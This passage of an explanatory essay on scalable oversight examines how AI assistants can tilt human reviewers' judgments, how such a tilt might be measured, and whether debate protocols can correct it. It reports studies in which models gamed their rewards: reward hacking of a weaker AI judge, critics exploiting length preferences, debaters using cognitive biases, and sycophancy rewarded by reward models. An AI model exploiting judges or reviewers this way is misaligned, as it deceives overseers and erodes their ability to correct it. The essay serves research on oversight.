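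It is weak evidence of a loop, however. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different tasks. Over the whole period, diversity on these topics fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version switches, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even if the loop caused a drop in diversity, that wouldn't show that people's beliefs became less accurate or their values worse.

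### Models that move apart

Feedback can also drive models apart. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained two copies of the same model on simulated user feedback based on American opinion surveys. One copy's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. On 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, the two copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. The copy with mostly Democratic users gave the more Democratic answers on average in all 15 runs.

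In one model family, the copies came to differ even on subjects the feedback had not covered, which could include immigration or culture. More feedback of the same kind also widened the gap. In a smaller test with a single run per condition, the copies differed on 21% of questions with ten simulated users per question and on 33% with fifty, though the users' opinions were no more extreme.

A full loop also requires people to choose models that suit their politics. An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. Törnberg and colleagues combined the two findings in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Models that started slightly to one side attracted users from that side, learned from them and moved further in that direction. Their starting and final positions correlated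 at 0.97. But no one has tested whether real people would sort themselves between the two trained copies, and a 90–10 split is far more extreme than the split in current chatbots' audiences.

When both copies learned from the general population's feedback, they differed on 3.8% of questions instead of 31.9%. Pooling feedback makes models more like one another, but it may not bring them closer to the intended values if everyone in the pool relies on the same assistant.

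Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove a related result for models retrained on outputs that their users select, when those outputs also change what the users like. With no other data, the process ends in one of several states, and whatever had an advantage at the start can take over completely. If developers add enough reference data from outside the loop, the process reaches the same end state from any starting point. This supports the view that the outcome depends on an independent part of the signal. The choice of reference data is also very important, because it helps determine where the process ends.

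### What repeated use does to reviewers

The reviewers change too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is for the rare case the machine can't handle. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. A reviewer of chatbot advice who no longer reads whole conversations could similarly forget how much a summary omits.

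Mitchell and colleagues describe how tired reviewers could affect training. A tired reviewer approves quickly, especially when an explanation is fluent. If developers count the approval as a success, training favors confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those make the next reviewer less careful. Sycophancy could have a similar effect. A 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI answers increased users' trust and dependence, according to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*.

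In the simple model, such changes raise both the weight on the assistant, r, and the smallest error that reviewers notice, d. Suppose the assistant carries 90% of the model's tilt, and neither it nor the reviewers add any of their own. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and d from 0.1 to 0.2, the tilt at which correction stops rises about fourfold, from 0.18 to 0.71, even though neither change would look dramatic to a manager.

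It is much less certain how fast real reviewers lose skill. The evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes mostly from other kinds of work, such as essay writing and programming. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that checking an agent's many actions in real time is harder than judging a search result. Reviewers can also improve with practice. Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters became more accurate at working without AI help over several rounds. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task unaided, which would maintain their skill and produce unassisted judgments.

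### When repeated correction reduced a bias

In some experiments, people's bias or error fell over repeated rounds. In the face experiment, the first group answered "sad" 57% of the time in the first block of trials and 52% afterward, so people reduced their own bias with practice. The second group did the same before it began interacting with the network. In the experiment with dots, people who worked with the accurate algorithm made smaller errors in the estimates they gave before seeing its answer, and they kept improving over five blocks. An assistant without a tilt can therefore improve the human judgment meant to check it.

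Shapira and colleagues found that selecting answers by score can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. On questions in which the user had a false belief, they compared a reward model's scores for 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Whether more rounds of correction help or do harm will depend on whether the right answers score higher.

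They also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Developers would need a reliable detector of agreement to apply it. Other researchers have reduced sycophancy with a penalty of this kind, but developers can't build a detector for a tilt that no one has identified.

*Alignment Tampering* tested several rounds of correction directly. In each round, the researchers collected new comparisons from the best model so far, added them to the old ones, trained a new reward model and used it to retrain the original model. The bias grew quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. No judge had objected to the bias, but by then the new comparisons came from models that put it in nearly every answer, so the better and worse answers both had it and choosing between them no longer rewarded it. The quality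 of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. The loop partly corrected itself, which is encouraging, but only after producing models that were almost completely biased.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have planted a tilt of known size in a model and then trained it for several rounds on AI-assisted human judgments. In such an experiment, reviewers would judge the model's answers with an assistant's help, the model would learn from their judgments, and researchers would build the next round's assistant from that model. A second group of reviewers would work without the assistant. Because the researchers would know the tilt's original size, they could see whether each round reduced it.

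The amount of reviewing depends mainly on how small a tilt the researchers want to follow. To tell a two-point difference in approval rates from chance, they would need about 10,000 judgments from each group in each round. With two groups and five rounds, that is about 100,000 judgments, or more than 3,300 hours of work at two minutes each. For a ten-point difference, 400 judgments per group and round would be enough, which would take about 130 hours in total. But people may notice and resist a large tilt, as some did in the hiring experiment when the AI's bias was extreme, so the smaller experiment could make correction look more effective than it would be against a slight tilt.

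## Whether a tilt that no one can locate can be measured or cancelled

Researchers who plant a tilt in a model know what to look for, but a developer whose reviewers already use an assistant usually doesn't know whether the assistant has a tilt or which cases the tilt affects. The developer can still try to measure how far assisted judgments lean overall and correct for it. Another option is to arrange the judging so that a limited number of human errors can't decide the outcome.

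### Comparing judgments with and without the assistant

The simplest measurement is a randomized comparison. A program sends each case at random either to a reviewer who has the assistant or to one who doesn't, and the developer compares the two groups' approval rates. Only chance decides which group judges a case, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the assistant. Each group needs this many judgments:

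n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the assistant raises approval from 50% to 52%, detecting the shift takes about 9,800 judgments in each group. A one-point shift takes four times as many, about 39,000, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

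Developers can save work by having assisted and unassisted reviewers judge the same cases, since differences between cases then add no noise. If the two disagree on 10% of cases, detecting a two-point shift takes about 2,000 cases, each judged twice. If they disagree on 30%, as they easily might on questions of value, it takes about 5,900.

The two groups should consist of different people. People in Vicente and colleagues' experiment kept making the assistant's errors after the researchers turned it off, so a reviewer who alternates between assisted and unassisted work may carry the assistant's tilt into the unassisted work. The comparison would then understate the assistant's effect. Separate groups avoid this, but one unusually strict reviewer can then affect hundreds of judgments in one group, so the developer needs more reviewers.

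A tilt is much harder to detect if nobody knows where it lies. Suppose it affects only the 4% of cases that involve family pressure, and raises approval of those from 50% to 80%. Overall approval rises by just 1.2 points, which takes about 27,000 judgments per group to detect. A developer who already suspected family pressure would need to compare only 36 such cases per group, which they could find by sorting through about 900 cases per group. But someone who tests 100 unaffected categories should expect about five false alarms.

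A randomized comparison can show that the assistant changes reviewers' judgments, but not which judgments are right. If the approval rate is two percentage points higher among assisted reviewers, the assistant may be playing down harms, or it may be pointing out merits that hurried people miss. Equal approval rates don't prove the assistant is safe, because it could make reviewers too lenient about one harm and too strict about another.

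### Correcting against an audited sample

The developer needs a standard to learn which group is closer to the intended values. Suppose a program randomly draws 500 cases that assisted reviewers have judged, and a panel of careful people reads the full record of each. In 7% of the cases, the assisted reviewers approved and the panel rejects, and in 3% the reverse happens. Relative to the panel, the assisted judgments have a tilt of 4 points toward approval. The standard error is the square root of (0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04²)/500, or 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7. The tilt is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 3,800 audited cases.

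The reviewers and the panel agree on 90% of these cases, but that shouldn't reassure developers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that with 90% agreement, the tilt can be anything up to ten points in either direction, depending on how the disagreements split. If the tilt differs from one model to the next, two models could be ranked in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart. The leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order. Developers also can't measure the tilt once and reuse the figure, because the same judge may lean differently on the next model.

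The audit corrects only the overall approval rate. If assisted reviewers approved 62% of 100,000 cases, the best estimate of the panel's approval rate is 58%. By the panel's standard, about 7,000 of the 62,000 approvals are wrong, but nobody knows which ones, so the developer can't simply fix the labels before training on them.

If 20 of the 35 wrong approvals in the audit involve family pressure, someone who reads them together will probably notice, and the developer will then know where the tilt lies. But if the tilt is spread thinly over dozens of kinds of harm, a reader may find no pattern in 35 cases.

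### How much cheap judgments can add

The method of combining a few trusted labels with many cheaper ones comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It takes the average of the cheap judgments over the large set and adds the average correction from the audited cases:

estimate = average cheap judgment + average of (trusted − cheap) in the audit

In the example this is 0.62 − 0.04, or 0.58. The 95% margin is about 2.8 points either side, compared with 4.3 for the panel's 500 judgments alone. Adding the other judgments therefore gives about the same precision as 1,200 panel judgments would.

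The basic version of prediction-powered inference can do worse than the trusted labels alone if the AI judgments are poor. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the AI judgments less weight when they predict the trusted labels badly. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the AI judgments must be independent of the audited data. If a developer uses the 500 audited cases to improve the assistant and then measures its tilt on the same 500, the tilt will look smaller than it is on other cases.

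The possible savings from cheap judgments depend on their correlation, ρ, with the trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the trusted labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), however many cheap judgments there are, provided the developer picks the audited cases at random and every judgment is a yes or no. They also show that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model under review gets a case right, ρ² is at most one half, so the cheap judgments at best double the value of the trusted labels.

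The gain can be much smaller. Suppose the panel would approve 95% of a good model's answers. The cheap judge wrongly approves 4% of all answers and wrongly rejects 2%, so it agrees with the panel 94% of the time. The squared correlation between their verdicts is only about 0.05, so adding the judge's verdicts to 500 trusted labels gives about the same precision as 528 trusted labels alone. Most of the agreement comes from answers that are plainly fine, but the developer wants to know about the bad 5%, and the judge approves four-fifths of those.

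On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The gains can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) is more favorable to AI judges, and identifies conditions in which a calibrated judge gives a more precise estimate than human evaluation alone on a limited budget. But it calibrates the judges by treating human preferences as the truth, which is the assumption in doubt here.

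The limit applies to any cheap judge, including crowdworkers, so it also applies to people who work with an assistant. Developers can still choose carefully where to use their trusted labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting AI ratings for every case and human ratings for a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of cases where the AI's ratings are poor predictors of human ratings.

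### Estimating the tilt without trusted labels

Developers would not need a panel if they could estimate a judge's tilt from its own verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons between answers can't reveal it. Suppose long answers beat short ones 73% of the time, which is a lead of about 1 on the logarithmic scale that reward models use. The long answers may be better by 1, or they may be equally good and the judge's bias toward length may add 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts doesn't help. In 48 sets of real AI verdicts, the researchers learned nothing more about the bias from 26 times as many comparisons.

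Statistical corrections for length depend on an assumption about how length relates to quality. When the assumption holds, the correction can help a lot, but when longer answers really are better, it removes credit for real quality. Xu and colleagues suggest either checking the correction against a few trusted labels or showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any difference in its verdicts must come from length.

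The second method works for length because length can change while quality stays the same. It doesn't work for family pressure, because ignoring the pressure is part of what makes the advice bad, so nobody can write two equally good versions that treat it differently. Trusted labels are therefore the only remaining option for a tilt in values.

### Who can supply trusted labels for values

A trusted label for a mathematics problem is the right answer, but for advice about a loan it is some group's considered judgment. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment and "plural and contested values" among the bottlenecks in human supervision. If half of a panel thinks that loyalty to a brother justifies the risk of a loan and half doesn't, there is no single label to audit against. A developer can still report the tilt relative to each half's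 judgment. If the tilt were seven points by one standard and one point by the other, the average of four would be inaccurate by both.

The panel may lean as well. In the simple model, assisted judgments have a tilt of (1 − r)h + r(sb + c), where h is the tilt of unassisted people, r is the weight they give the assistant, and sb + c is the assistant's total tilt. If the panel has the same tilt h, the audit measures only the difference:

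r(sb + c − h)

Suppose unaided reviewers lean by 3 points (h = 3), the assistant leans by 8, and assisted reviewers give the assistant's view a weight of 0.8 (r = 0.8). Assisted judgments then lean by 7 points, but the audit detects only 4 because it compares them with unaided judgments that already lean by 3. If the assistant also leans by 3, the audit detects nothing, although every group of judges leans by 3. Correcting against a panel gives the estimate the panel's own tilt, so the error grows if the panel leans more than the assisted reviewers do.

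A panel can avoid the part of the tilt that the assistant adds if its members have never used the assistant, they read the original conversations, and a program draws the cases. This is feasible, since three readers spending 20 minutes each per conversation would need 500 hours in total for 500 cases. Finding people whom AI hasn't influenced in other ways is harder, and even they may share some of its tilt, as Spiro's forecasters seemed to before ChatGPT launched.

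### Setting two AIs against each other

An audit needs a panel that the developer trusts, whereas debate is meant to get good verdicts from people who make mistakes. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides which of them won, and developers train both to win. In the lending example, one AI, Alice, might argue that the chatbot's advice was acceptable, while the other, Bob, argues that it wasn't. Bob can win by quoting the three messages about the brother, so training rewards it for finding them, even if it would give them little weight itself. This incentive is the main reason to hope that debate could cancel a tilt in what people get to see.

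Debate can also handle questions too large for a person. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, and they continue until they reach a question that a person can answer. If each claim has 99 parts and the debate goes three levels deep, checking everything would take 970,299 answers, whereas a single debate takes one.

Geoffrey Irving of AISI, who proposed debate with colleagues in 2018, describes it in his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* as a shortcut through a huge calculation that ultimately depends on human answers. If those answers are systematically wrong, the full calculation may be wrong too, and then a perfectly played debate will reach the same wrong result. AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the claim that a system that does well in debates is mostly honest. That claim is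 hard to defend if false arguments can win by appealing to people's errors.

### Overruling a fraction of human answers

Irving's proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, though nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of errors of that size. So people's real errors can't make a false claim win if they are within the limit.

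Suppose ε is 1%. If Alice's case depends entirely on one human answer, Bob will probably overrule it and win. If she has many separate lines of evidence and needs only some of them, Bob may be unable to overrule enough answers to defeat her.

The rule would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. The debaters can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, and he starts afresh each time so that his answers stay consistent. Sampling questions then shows whether he rejects too many. Irving admits that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and that it is less clear what happens when the debaters have limited ability.

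The proposal also has to specify which questions the 1% refers to, because debaters may steer toward questions very different from the ones people ordinarily face. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and a debater defending a false claim learns to steer toward that 1%. If 60% of the questions that reach people then come from it, most of their answers will be wrong. Irving warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make debate safe. Developers can run debates to see which questions come up, but that doesn't tell them how often people answer those questions correctly. In debates about advice, a debater might steer toward borderline questions about how much pressure is too much, where a slight tilt changes the most answers.

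Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε when many questions have no known true answers. He also suspected the rule might be too strict. In his example, the judge can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can overrule every one of them and Alice loses even if she is right. The same could happen with advice, since questions about family loans are a very small share of the questions people get asked.

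Besides comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams, Irving suggested choosing ε, the margin of error, by what is practical. Developers could raise it until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest margin at which the system is still useful, which may be well below the margin developers need. If the system stops being useful when ε reaches 2% and people are wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply, and developers wouldn't learn this from the procedure.

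Another commenter wanted a more detailed theory of human error. He wrote that mistakes from tiredness may be mostly random, while manipulation can produce errors that are all in the same direction.

### What later debate experiments found

The best evidence that debate can offset unknown errors in a judge comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge, whose approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers then added a critic, which did not require listing the judge's weaknesses first, and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that peak. Training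 on the true answers reached 77.3%.

But in early trials the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques, writing longer and longer ones and winning on almost every problem. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They had the right answers, which they used only for evaluation, so they could see that the judge was failing. On questions of value, the approval rate would rise in the same way, but no accuracy curve would show that anything was wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise tests only subjects with checkable answers.

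Debaters can also exploit human judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or the persuasive effect of an early claim. These techniques shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which technique mattered. The figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. Debaters trained to win would also keep the techniques that work, though, although their opponents could learn to point them out.

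People's existing beliefs can have a similar effect. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories after hearing from either two debaters or a single adviser. Between 24% and 29% of the wrong verdicts in each setting involved a dishonest speaker appealing to a false intuition the judge already held. Alice would easily win over a reviewer who thinks family pressure rarely matters.

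Carro and colleagues found that debates helped people more than a single adviser did, and they also tested groups. When several people read a debate and voted, with more weight for confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering did not clearly improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, discussion helped panels of seven different models but slightly hurt panels of seven copies of one model. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. These results favor collecting separate votes from varied judges.

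A debate can also mislead people even if it reaches the right answer and every statement in it is true, because the choice and framing of the evidence can change what the judge believes about other things (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026). Reviewers who judge hundreds of debates might reach good verdicts on each and still gradually pick up a sense of which harms are worth mentioning.

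Debate is not yet a working safeguard. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using it in production.

### When every answer leans

Irving's assumption fits cases where most human answers are right and a few are badly wrong. A tilt may make every answer slightly wrong, and whether the margin for error covers this depends on how an argument combines the answers.

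If the argument relies on an average, a small margin can be enough. Suppose people rate harms from 0 to 10, and the questions in the argument are typical of the full range. Overruling 1% of the answers can change the average by at most 0.1 points. An argument that still holds after any such change would also hold if every answer were tilted by 0.1 points, but not necessarily if every answer were tilted by half a point.

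Majority votes can make a tilt much larger, because they cancel random errors but leave the tilt. Suppose the majority answer to 99 yes-or-no questions decides a claim. Fair judges would be evenly split on each question, but a tilt raises the chance of each "yes" to 52%. If the answers are otherwise independent, the majority answer is "yes" about 65% of the time. If the majority of 99 such claims then decides a larger claim, the result is "yes" 99.9% of the time.

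A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), guards against some of this by letting Bob win if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. In the paper's example, Alice says that most papers in a field support her claim. If she says two-thirds do and in truth no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she is counting on don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she says 50 of 99 do, a single mistake would overturn the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so under the new rule she loses for making such a fragile argument.

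The same rule would block a claim that rests on a 51–48 split, the kind of claim that a slight tilt decides. But under this rule, debate can't settle closely balanced questions of value. The side that has to prove its case loses them, so the developer decides many close cases by choosing whether Alice defends the advice or attacks it.

The rule gives less protection when a tilt is slight overall but strong in one kind of case. If the tilt raises approval from 50% to 80% in cases involving family pressure, Alice can build her argument entirely from such cases. About 79 of 99 answers will then support her, and the argument will look very stable. Bob can challenge any one of those answers, but the people who settle the challenge have the same tilt. Li and colleagues, like earlier theorists of debate, treat human judgment as a source that debaters can consult but not look inside. They prove that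 under this assumption no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on the problems it covers.
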